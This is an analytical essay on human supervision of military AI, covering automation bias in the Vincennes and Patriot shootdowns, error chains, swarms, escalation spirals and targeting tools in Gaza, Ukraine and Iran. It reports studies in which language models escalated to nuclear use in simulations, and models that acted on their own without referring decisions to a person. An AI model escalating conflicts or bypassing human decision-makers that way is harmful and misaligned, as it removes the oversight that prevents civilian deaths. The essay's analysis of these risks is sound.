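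On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing everyone on board. Puscas blames a poorly designed display, which did contribute. But according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's sensors had collected accurate data, and the crew misread or misreported some of it.

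The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from a joint civil-military airport. An operator queried its transponder, a device that replies with an identifying code, and received a code that Iranian F-14 fighters had used. The equipment kept querying the place the operator had selected instead of following the aircraft, so the reply may have come from a military plane still on the ground. The code never appeared again, but the crew had already labelled the airliner an F-14.

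After that, some of the crew saw what they expected to see. Shortly before the captain fired, the sailor coordinating the air picture reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although his own console would have shown it climbing steadily. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people reject data that don't fit what they expect. The captain's senior adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him, and the large screen the captain was watching couldn't show altitude.

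The two officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it decided whether the ship fired, since the aircraft was flying towards the ship from a military airfield during a gunfight and hadn't answered repeated warnings. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner.

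Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion because, they say, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. Crowe's review contradicts this. Aegis could track the aircraft but couldn't identify its type, a task he called "still a matter for human judgment", so the crew had no correct identification to reject.

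### Patriot: people accepted a wrong classification

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The machine made the first mistake. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that Patriot's software misidentified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, though the battery faced only those that Iraq might have.

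The crew queried the Tornado's transponder, which had probably lost power, and got no answer. This check added little because the software already counted a missing answer as a sign of a hostile missile. The battery also lacked a second set of identification codes that coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

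Patriot's software also misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a Patriot unit shot it down, killing the pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, two of them against friendly aircraft. Hawley writes that the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than 10 seconds to decide, while the British inquiry says they had about a minute. The two times may be measured from different moments.

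The crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Earlier Army tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but Hawley found that the operators' training never covered this. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors and never tested whether they could. Hawley therefore warns against blaming the crews too much, since they had largely done what the Army taught them.

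The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Almost a third of all alarms would then have been false, even though the software handled 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly. A crew that has trained only on real attacks will not expect so many false alarms.

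In the Vincennes and Tornado cases a person decided to fire, so a rule requiring only a human decision would have prevented neither shootdown. Crowe suggested that the large screen on ships like the Vincennes should show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and that a senior officer should confirm important reports that arrive just before firing. Software could also raise an alert when a spoken report contradicts the radar. None of this would have helped the Patriot crew, whose system clearly showed an incoming missile. They needed narrower criteria, practice with false alarms, and information that didn't depend on the Tornado's transponder. The Defense Science Board also recommended giving Patriot operators more control. But telling every crew to distrust its machines would be a bad rule, because the Vincennes crew should have paid more attention to theirs.

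### Counting the errors that get through

Inquiries don't record the mistakes that crews caught, so they can't show how often supervision works. A test could. Suppose, with invented figures, that software recommends 1,000 attacks and 50 of the recommendations are wrong:

errors left = wrong recommendations × (1 − catch rate)

If 50 of a machine's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, supervisors who catch 20 per cent of the errors miss 40, and those who catch 80 per cent miss 10. Both groups will also veto some of the 950 sound recommendations.

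| Supervisor | Errors caught | Sound recommendations vetoed | Errors left | Wrongful vetoes | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Trusting | 20% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 94.1% |
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 10 | 95 | 89.5% |
| Vetoes four in five at random | 80% | 80% | 10 | 760 | 23.0% |

The percentage of correct decisions is a poor measure, because the supervisor who approves everything gets the best score. The catch rate is also inadequate by itself, because a supervisor who vetoes at random can catch the same 80 per cent of mistakes as a careful one. Subtracting the rate of wrongful vetoes from the catch rate roughly shows whether a supervisor can tell good recommendations from bad ones. The careful supervisor scores 70 points, the trusting one scores 18, and those who approve everything or veto at random score zero.

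The careful supervisor prevents 30 more mistaken attacks than the trusting one but also blocks 76 more sound ones. Being careful therefore does less harm overall if a mistaken attack is more than about two and a half times (76 ÷ 30) as harmful as blocking a sound one. That is almost certainly true above the road, but on a ship under missile attack the trusting supervisor may be the safer choice.

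Supervisors can also catch a smaller share of mistakes when the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. For example, if an update reduced wrong recommendations from 50 to 20, but the share that supervisors caught fell from 80 to 40 per cent, 12 errors would get through instead of 10. A force would therefore have to measure that share again after each major update.

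Measuring how often operators catch the machine's mistakes takes a lot of work. At a minute each, 1,000 recommendations would keep one operator busy for nearly 17 hours. If 50 of them were wrong and the operator caught 40, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent. Testers could save time by making half of the recommendations wrong, but the operator would soon notice how unreliable the software was and check it more carefully than in a real operation.

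None of the rules discussed so far sets a minimum catch rate or a maximum number of uncaught errors. A May 2025 draft of the UN text, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, asked for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but a state cannot tell from that wording when it has done enough. A single figure for all weapons would make little sense because the harm from a wrongful veto varies so much, but a state could set one for each weapon and type of mission, and refuse to count human approval as a safeguard until its crews met it. If the Army had done this with Patriot, it would have had to test its assumption about the operators.

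### Training, delay and independent evidence

Training is the most familiar remedy. By October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. The cadets' results are mildly encouraging, but the British inquiry described the Patriot crew as fully trained, so the content of the training matters. Hawley quotes a Defense Science Board recommendation that crews practise on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Such exercises should include both false alarms and odd-looking alarms that turn out to be real, or crews may learn only to veto more often. Operators would also need regular practice at classifying targets without the software to keep the skill.

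The Army struggled to put this into practice. In 2005 and 2006, as the Army prepared a unit to test improved Patriot software, Hawley's team saw soldiers complete the training events without reaching the required performance. During the test itself, failures similar to those of 2003 happened all too often. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system. A minimum rate for catching the system's mistakes would be a good addition, because an operator can understand a system's weaknesses in a classroom and still miss its mistakes on the screen.

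A forced delay between the recommendation and the attack gives people time to look again. The best evidence for it comes from the Tornado case, where the British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Delay is useful when better evidence is on its way. On the Vincennes, the captain's adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but the captain held off because the ship had detected no electronic signals that confirmed the threat. While he waited, he received false reports that the aircraft was descending, and he gave the order to fire when it was about ten miles away. The delay would have helped more if someone had been required to use it to read the aircraft's altitude from a console.

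Independent evidence can expose a mistake even to someone who trusts the machine. Suppose a second careful supervisor also catches 80 per cent of the errors, but judges from different information. Both would miss the same error only 4 per cent of the time, so if either can veto an attack, 2 of the 50 errors would get through instead of 10. Wrongful vetoes, however, would rise from 95 to about 180. If the second supervisor only reads the first one's conclusion, 10 errors still get through.

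Crews can easily mistake agreement for independent confirmation. Three other people on the Vincennes supported the report that the airliner was descending, but the inquiry couldn't establish that they had reached this conclusion separately. A sailor also looked for the flight in the published timetable, a source independent of the ship's sensors. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the sailor didn't find it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and its route crossed a time zone.

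An easy way to get an independent judgement is to hide the software's answer until the operator has classified the target, as in the aircraft experiments. An operator watching a road from above could classify every truck this way, but would catch only the mistakes visible in the picture. There is no time for this during a missile raid, so the independent evidence has to come from another machine, such as a second radar or a data link to air traffic control. The British inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. A second machine provides no independent check if it has copied its classification from the first.

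## What happens when weapons act on other machines' outputs

A munition can work as designed and still attack the wrong truck if another machine gave it the wrong target. Machines can affect one another in a chain, in a group or as opponents. In a chain, one system's output is the next one's input. For example, a drone films a road, a classifier labels a truck as a missile launcher, planning software assigns a munition to the truck, and the munition attacks. In a group, several machines divide a task, as when six munitions each search part of a province. Opposing systems react to each other's actions even if they exchange no messages, as when one navy's uncrewed boats advance because another navy's have.

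### What gets lost along a chain

Suppose the drone's sensor, the classifier and the planner are each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent:

chance that all three are right = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

At least one part therefore makes an error in about one case in seven, although each part tested separately would err in only one in twenty. For the whole chain to be right 95 per cent of the time, each part would have to be right about 98.3 per cent of the time. If the errors aren't independent, the chain could be right anywhere from 85 per cent of the time, if no two parts ever fail on the same truck, to 95 per cent, if they always fail together. Some of these errors don't endanger civilians, such as when a planner overlooks a real launcher.

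Messages between machines can also leave out information that the next machine needs. Suppose the classifier reports every truck that scores above 80 per cent, but sends only the word "launcher". The planner then can't distinguish a truck that scored 81 from one that scored 99, and may choose the doubtful one because it is closer to a munition. A message may also omit the time of the sighting. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour is three kilometres away after three minutes, so the munition may arrive at the old position and find a different truck that fits the profile.

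Different manufacturers may also use the same label for different things. One company might use "military vehicle" to describe a vehicle's type, while another company's planner is programmed to interpret the label as meaning that soldiers are using the vehicle now. "No civilians detected" is more dangerous, because it could mean that a camera searched the area and found nobody, or that no camera looked. A person reading the message might ask which it was, but a planner built to take only a yes or a no will process both cases the same way.

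An update to one part can change what the whole chain does. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) shows that making one model more accurate can make a later one perform worse, for instance because the later model now needs more training data than it has. The problem can arise even if the later part follows a fixed rule. Suppose the planner assigns trucks that score above 90 directly to a munition and refers the rest to an officer. A new version of the classifier makes fewer mistakes but gives higher scores, so trucks that used to score 85 now score 92. The officer no longer sees them, although nobody changed the planner or decided to reduce the officer's role.

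Replacing a language model in such a chain could have a similar effect. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured how confident language models had to be before they made a decision themselves instead of referring it upward. This threshold differed by 25 percentage points between two sizes of Qwen3.5, and by 38 between two small versions of GPT-5. The tasks were simple yes-or-no predictions, and training largely corrected the behaviour, but an engineer would have to test for it. A buyer who assumed that the larger model was a better version of the smaller one would misjudge how often a person got to decide.

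### When two machines agree

A force could add a second classifier to catch the first one's mistakes. If each is wrong about 5 per cent of trucks and the errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.25 per cent of trucks (0.05 × 0.05), or 25 in 10,000. If engineers trained the two alike, they may fail on the same trucks, and both could be wrong about as many as 5 per cent, or 500 in 10,000. In that worst case, the second classifier would catch none of the first one's mistakes, and its agreement would make the operator more confident in each of them.

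Several studies suggest that independence is a poor assumption. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared pairs of simple classifiers that read the internal activity of language models. The second classifier exposed only a third to two-fifths of the better one's mistakes, and using models from different families barely helped. If the same shares held for the trucks, 300 to 333 of the 500 mistakes would get past both classifiers.

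Language models from separate companies share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so a more accurate second model may be less useful as a check than its score suggests. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect shared errors in image classifiers too, although they could behave differently. Companies that design their own vision models often train them on the same public image datasets, which is likely to give the models the same weaknesses.

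A different type of sensor is usually a better check than a second program analysing the same image. Radar, for example, still works in the dark, though a good decoy might fool both radar and a camera. Testers can measure how often two systems make the same error by showing both the same objects. By the arithmetic used earlier for test records, they would need about 1,200 objects without a shared error to establish that the rate of shared errors is below 0.25 per cent.

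Two reports can also agree because one repeats the other. Suppose one truck in 100 on a road is a launcher, and a drone's report multiplies the odds that a truck is a launcher by ten. The report raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9 per cent. If a second drone passes on the first one's report and the planner counts it as new evidence, the probability rises to about 50 per cent. Another repetition counted the same way raises it to 91 per cent, although no machine has looked at the truck a second time.

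### Where a person's instruction enters a group

A swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate with one another, usually without central direction. *Swarm Robotics*, a 2020 study for UNIDIR by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, described military swarms as still experimental. It distinguished several ways of organising a swarm, which differ in where a person's instruction enters.

With central coordination, the operator sends a command to one controlling machine, which assigns tasks to the others. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control. An enemy who destroys the controller can cripple the group unless another machine can take over. In a leader-based group, the command goes to several leaders, each of which directs its own squad. With distributed coordination, the operator broadcasts a goal to the whole group, and the machines work out among themselves how to achieve it. They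 may vote, hold a kind of auction for tasks, or react to what their neighbours do.

In another distributed design, each machine carries a library of behaviours that engineers wrote beforehand, and the operator selects one, such as searching an area. Much of the human instruction is therefore given at the design stage.

| Coordination | Where the instruction enters | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
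| Central | At one controlling machine | The controller misreads the command and misdirects the whole group |
| Leader-based | At several leaders, which pass it on | One squad acts on a new order while another still follows the old one |
| Distributed | At every machine, as a shared goal | The operator can't predict which machine will do what |
| Distributed, with a library of behaviours | In the engineers' programs, from which the operator chooses | The group meets a situation that the engineers didn't foresee |

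Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compared these designs on predictability, speed, resilience, technical sophistication and how easily an operator can influence the group. No design was best on every criterion. Centrally coordinated groups are easier to predict and influence, while distributed groups react faster and survive losses better. These are relative judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that militaries face an awkward choice, because the features that keep a group working under fire tend to reduce the operator's influence over it.

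They also found no general method for predicting how a group of machines will behave from each machine's rules. Suppose six single-use munitions are programmed to join in when any one of them attacks, because a radar site is hard to destroy with one warhead. If one munition mistakes a farmhouse for a radar site, all six will strike it, whereas without the rule only one would. The rule makes the average number of mistaken strikes about six times as high, even though no sensor or classifier has become less accurate.

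Stopping a group is harder than stopping one weapon. If each munition has a 99 per cent chance of receiving an abort command, independently of the others, every munition in a group of six will receive it 94 per cent of the time. In a group of fifty, the chance falls to about 61 per cent, so in roughly two attempts out of five at least one munition will continue. In practice, a jammer would probably cut off many of them at once.

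Limits on the whole group can work better than commands to each machine. When the US Air Force tested Perdix, a group of 103 small drones, planners asked for a flight plan for every drone. The drones chose their own paths in flight, so the planners had to learn to plan around "a box" that the group would stay inside. The ICRC wants this kind of limit on area.

A cap on the number of strikes is harder to enforce. If a commander allows six munitions three strikes in total, each munition needs a current count of the strikes the others have made. If they lose contact with one another, they may exceed the cap. Before launch, the commander could avoid this by authorizing only three of them to attack. The cap would then hold without communication, but the group would lose a permitted strike whenever one of the three crashed or found no target.

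### When opposing machines react to each other

Two systems can produce a result that neither side wanted even if both work as designed. In an invented example, two navies, Blue and Red, use software that automatically sends uncrewed patrol boats into a disputed strait in response to the other side's boats. Blue's software is deliberately restrained and sends 0.8 boats for every Red boat, while Red's sends 1.5 for every Blue boat. Each full exchange therefore multiplies the number of boats by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. If Blue begins with ten boats, it will have about 62 after ten exchanges.

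Blue's engineers might never see this in their tests. If they simulated their system against a copy of itself, each exchange would multiply the number of boats by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the confrontation would soon die down. They can't find the problem without knowing Red's figure, which Red has good reason to keep secret.

The best-known real example of such a spiral comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, when investors were already nervous, a large mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the US regulators' report, quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell.

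High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within moments, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report as calling this a "hot potato" effect. These trades added to the volume, and a program that sells a fixed share of volume sells more when volume rises. The futures fell about 3 per cent in three minutes. By 2:45 p.m. buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

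An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Futures prices steadied when trading resumed, and 23 minutes later they had nearly recovered. But many individual shares and funds kept falling after the pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading during the crash. Their programs apparently traded as usual in a market where doing so had become harmful. A person had chosen what the selling program would sell, how much and at what rate, but had not set a minimum price. This resembles a commander specifying the target and pace of an attack without limiting its effects.

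The flash crash differs from a military spiral in several ways. The exchange could stop buyers and sellers at the same moment, but no authority can do that to two navies. Exchanges also cancelled some of the worst trades afterwards, while nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. The traders wanted to make money and had nothing to gain from a crash as such, whereas an enemy may try to provoke a reaction. On the other hand, boats need time to move and munitions run out, so most military spirals would develop more slowly than a financial one and give people more chances to step in. The flash crash shows that properly functioning machines can together cause a sudden collapse, but it can't be used to estimate how often weapons would do so.

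### War games and simulations

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) about a future crisis in East Asia. In the game, China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had many autonomous systems. RAND concluded that the speed of these systems had led to inadvertent escalation.

In a wargame described by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the United States and Japan held a naval exercise with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, a move the American players couldn't understand. When the blockade failed, China began a submarine campaign, sank an uncrewed cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine,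 the first loss of life in the game, and China launched a full missile attack on their fleets.

This sequence is better evidence of misunderstanding than of the dangers of speed. The Americans couldn't tell what the lone destroyer was for, and China may have thought attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft was safer than it was. The decision to sink the submarine came after several rounds of provocation, and there is no sign that a machine forced anyone to decide in seconds. The result of a single game also depends heavily on its players, who had to imagine how such machines would behave.

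More recent studies let language models make the decisions. An influential 2024 experiment by Rivera and others put five models in charge of imaginary countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated at first and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful actions were more common.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match it. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and informed only that model of the change.

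Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and the other side could not tell them from deliberate moves. Three times a model reached all-out nuclear war, twice because an accident had made an already extreme choice worse. The opponent reduced its level of force after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

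The models' behaviour also depended on the scenario. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. A military that had tested this model only in crises without a deadline would still have thought it cautious.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result from Payne's. In their game, AI players in a border crisis avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when League and Dawson gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list. They say they can't tell which difference between the studies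 explains the results. If the objective does, the person who writes it has more influence over escalation, and more responsibility for it, than Payne's results suggest.

The models' answers also vary when nothing important has changed. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on many versions of 151 scenarios. They asked each model every question five times, reordering the options each time. In the crisis scenarios, the models gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8 per cent for one model to 23 per cent for another. A staff that replaced one model with another could therefore get quite different advice about the same crisis.

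Jensen and colleagues posed single questions, so their study can't show two systems provoking each other. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared experts with simulated players in a Taiwan Strait crisis, can't show this either, because the players' first moves did not affect the situation they faced next. Payne's simulation includes reactions, but between imaginary heads of state. None of these studies tested the software that steers patrol boats or assigns munitions, which is probably simpler and much faster. They are most useful as warnings about replacing models without testing the replacements, and about accidents that the other side can't recognise as accidents.

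### Standards, limits, pauses and tests

Shared data standards would prevent some of the loss of information along a chain. A standard message about the truck could include the time of the sighting, the sensor that made it, the classifier's uncertainty and the exact meaning of "launcher". It could also record where the information came from, so that a planner wouldn't count one sighting three times. This is probably the easiest remedy, and forces can adopt it without the enemy's agreement. But a standard that requires a classifier to report its confidence can't ensure that the figure is accurate. Two companies' classifiers could both report 90 per cent confidence and comply with the standard, even if one is right nine times in ten at that level and the other only six.

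Limits on delegated retasking restrict which tasks machines may reassign without asking a person. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a radar by a munition with a small warhead, and that munition crashes. The group may pass the task to another munition with a warhead five times as large, which would put the house next door in more danger. A reasonable rule would let machines hand over a task only if the target stays the same and the expected harm is no greater, and would otherwise require a new human decision. Each handover has to be compared with what the person originally approved. If each one could instead move the search area two kilometres from the previous one, ten handovers could move it twenty kilometres without breaking the rule.

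A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when something unusual happens. A force could use one to make a group of munitions hold fire after, say, three attacks in a minute, until an officer had looked at the results. In the flash crash of May 2010, shares kept falling after trading in futures paused, so the safeguard needed to cover more than one product. US regulators then approved rules that would stop trading in a share across all American markets for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Similarly, pausing the munitions would achieve little if artillery kept firing at targets from the same list.

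Circuit breakers are much less attractive against an enemy, who can trigger them deliberately. If a navy's boats stop when too many Red boats approach, Red can stop them by sending that many. A five-second pause would also use up a fifth of the 25 seconds that the crew in the earlier example had to deal with an incoming missile. Pauses therefore suit attacks on fixed or slow targets better than defence against missiles. A pause that bound both sides would be more useful, but each would have to trust the other to keep to it.

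Restraint by one side can still help. Experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused (Breaking Defense, 2024). In the patrol boat example, if Blue cut its response from 0.8 boats to 0.6, each exchange would multiply the number of boats by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the build-up would shrink even if Red changed nothing. A cut to 0.7 would only slow the growth.

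Joint testing means testing the chain or group as a whole, with the software versions that will work together. It is the only one of these remedies that could reveal an unexpected interaction before a war, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If a force links five systems and has three software versions of each in service, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and running 3,000 trials on each would take 729,000 trials. It is more practical to fix one set of versions for an operation and test that set, but this delays some updates, including ones that correct known faults. Even then, the force can't test against the enemy's real software. It can vary its assumptions about Red's response and look for the point at which a confrontation starts to escalate. That would at least have exposed the problem with Blue's patrol boats.

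### Why control over each weapon is not control over the network

Most proposals about human control assume one operator with one weapon or a few. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that this assumption doesn't hold for swarms, where directing each machine individually is impossible and would defeat the purpose. They argue that people have to control the swarm as a whole, and they reject the idea that interaction between machines inevitably removes human control.

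A chain presents a different problem, because each person in it may control only one part. Suppose an analyst watching the drone's video notices that the truck is parked outside a clinic. The analyst can redirect the drone but has no link to the munition. The munition's operator can abort the attack but sees only a symbol marked "launcher". Nobody in the network can both judge the attack and stop it. Inspectors who examined each post separately would miss this problem, because they would find an attentive human with working controls at each one.

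Responsibility can divide in the same way, so that nobody meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. The drone's maker understands the camera, the software company understands the planner, and the commander may know only that both passed their tests. Even a well-informed commander's knowledge can become out of date after a monthly update.

Legal definitions can also fail to cover the network as a whole. The drone in the example doesn't attack anything, and the munition goes where the planner sends it, so a state could say neither is an autonomous weapon. The UN draft's phrase about a combination of weapons and technology could help close this gap, as could the change CSIS wants in the American directive.

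Rules for a network would therefore have to cover each attack from the first sensor to the explosion. They would have to name the person who judges whether the attack is lawful and specify what information that person receives. Limits on area, time and the number of strikes would have to apply to the whole operation. An order to stop would have to reach every machine that could still carry out the attack, including any that had taken over the task from another. The analyst who spots the clinic needs a way to hold back the munition, even if it belongs to a different unit.

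## Whether human approval in current wars amounts to control

In recent wars, people have usually kept the formal decision to attack, while software has taken over much of the work leading up to it. Reports from Gaza and Iran describe officers approving targets that a program had found or ranked. In Ukraine, a pilot may choose a target and let the drone finish the attack on its own. Air-defence crews have used computers for part of their work for decades, and some scholars think the crews' habits have already lowered the standard of control that armed forces accept.

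### What air defence has made normal

*Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (Bode and Huelss, 2021) argues that diplomats are trying to write a standard of human control that armed forces have already set in practice. Engineers and crews develop, test and use weapons without public debate, and their routines come to define what seems appropriate. If armed forces consider an operator to be in control even with only seconds to confirm a computer's classification, a treaty that demands more has to overturn an accepted practice.

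Bode and Huelss's main example is the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 without the information they needed to doubt the computer. Bode and Huelss also cite a 2016 attack in Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan reportedly struck a bus with a Harop, a loitering munition related to Harpy, and killed seven people. This example is weaker because the Harop's autonomous mode homes in on radars and a bus has no radar, so an operator probably guided the munition.

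*Meaning-less human control* (2021), a larger study by Bode and Tom Watts published by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, covers 28 air-defence systems and several notorious failures, including the shootdowns of a Malaysian airliner in 2014 and a Ukrainian one in 2020. Bode and Watts conclude that automation has, under some conditions, made human control over specific decisions to use force "increasingly meaningless".

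The public knows most about the cases in which supervision failed, so the known cases are a biased sample. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode explains that such crises often led more people to speak up and produced more reports on how the systems worked. The Pentagon's advisers also responded to the Patriot shootdowns by recommending more control for operators, which suggests that they thought the shootdowns fell short of the standard.

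The UN talks provide better evidence for Bode and Huelss. Singapore's objection to Ireland's proposal on lasting human control rested on air defence, so a practice developed for incoming missiles influenced a rule meant for every autonomous weapon. The ICRC, however, cites the same practice in favour of strict limits. Decades of air defence have made it normal to give an operator only a few seconds to act against a missile, but that doesn't show that a few seconds are acceptable when the target is a person at home.

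### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. One tracks mobile phones to monitor evacuations. The Gospel lists buildings to attack, Lavender rates people by their suspected links to armed groups, and Where's Daddy? purportedly shows when a target is in a particular place.

The best-known account of Lavender comes from unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to the Israeli magazine +972. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' accounts, the program scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and its list of potential targets reportedly reached 37,000 people at one point. One officer, in a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), calls the human role a "rubber stamp" and describes spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target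 was a man. The officers knew that Lavender made what they regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the Israeli military calls some of the claims "baseless in fact" and denies that Lavender produces a list of confirmed fighters whom the military may attack. The Conversation quotes its position that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target is lawful. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, likewise describe the software as a very preliminary step, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers analyse the recommendations in a "target room".

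Both accounts could be true, because the military describes what analysts must do, while the officers describe what some analysts did. Records of how long analysts kept each file open, what they looked at and how many targets they rejected would settle much of the argument, but outsiders don't have them.

If the officers' figures are right, the list contained about 3,700 people whom Lavender had wrongly marked. Checking that a target is male could remove women from the list, but it can't distinguish a fighter from a man with no connection to one. The check would therefore catch none of the wrongly marked men, even if the analyst spent an hour on it.

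A proper check would need more evidence as well as more time. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, or 39 days' work for twenty analysts on eight-hour shifts. An Israeli intelligence source told Middle East Eye that having a person review every machine-generated target was "not feasible at all", The Conversation reports. That may have been true at the army's pace and with its staff, but commanders had some choice about both. A ship's crew has to respond before an incoming missile hits, but a force planning to bomb a man in his house can usually wait until someone has confirmed who he is.

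### The last seconds of a drone attack in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine jam radio links, so a pilot can lose contact with a drone just before it strikes. Some drones carry software that finishes the attack. After the pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen, the software follows the marked shape in the camera image and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails.

If the link fails 500 metres from the truck and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, nobody can intervene for the last 20 seconds. That is as long as the reported review in Gaza, but by then the pilot has already found the truck, looked at its surroundings and chosen it. Someone may still walk out of a house in that time, and the pilot can't stop the strike. This risk is much smaller than on a nine-hour search, because far less can change in 20 seconds.

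Whether this drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what its software does when smoke hides the truck. If the drone turns away or continues to the truck's last position, it is still carrying out the pilot's choice. If it finds the most similar vehicle nearby and attacks that, the software has selected the target. A small change to the program could therefore turn a guided weapon into an autonomous one without changing anything an inspector could see from outside. There is no reliable public count of how often these drones finish attacks alone or hit something other than the marked object.

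Letting the software find targets from the start is harder. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, estimates that automatic targeting finds "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This helps explain why pilots still choose targets themselves. It doesn't show how dangerous automatic targeting would be to civilians, because it measures how often the software misses real targets, not how often it mistakes something like a family car for a tank.

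### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

American officials have spoken more openly about the software used in their war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds".

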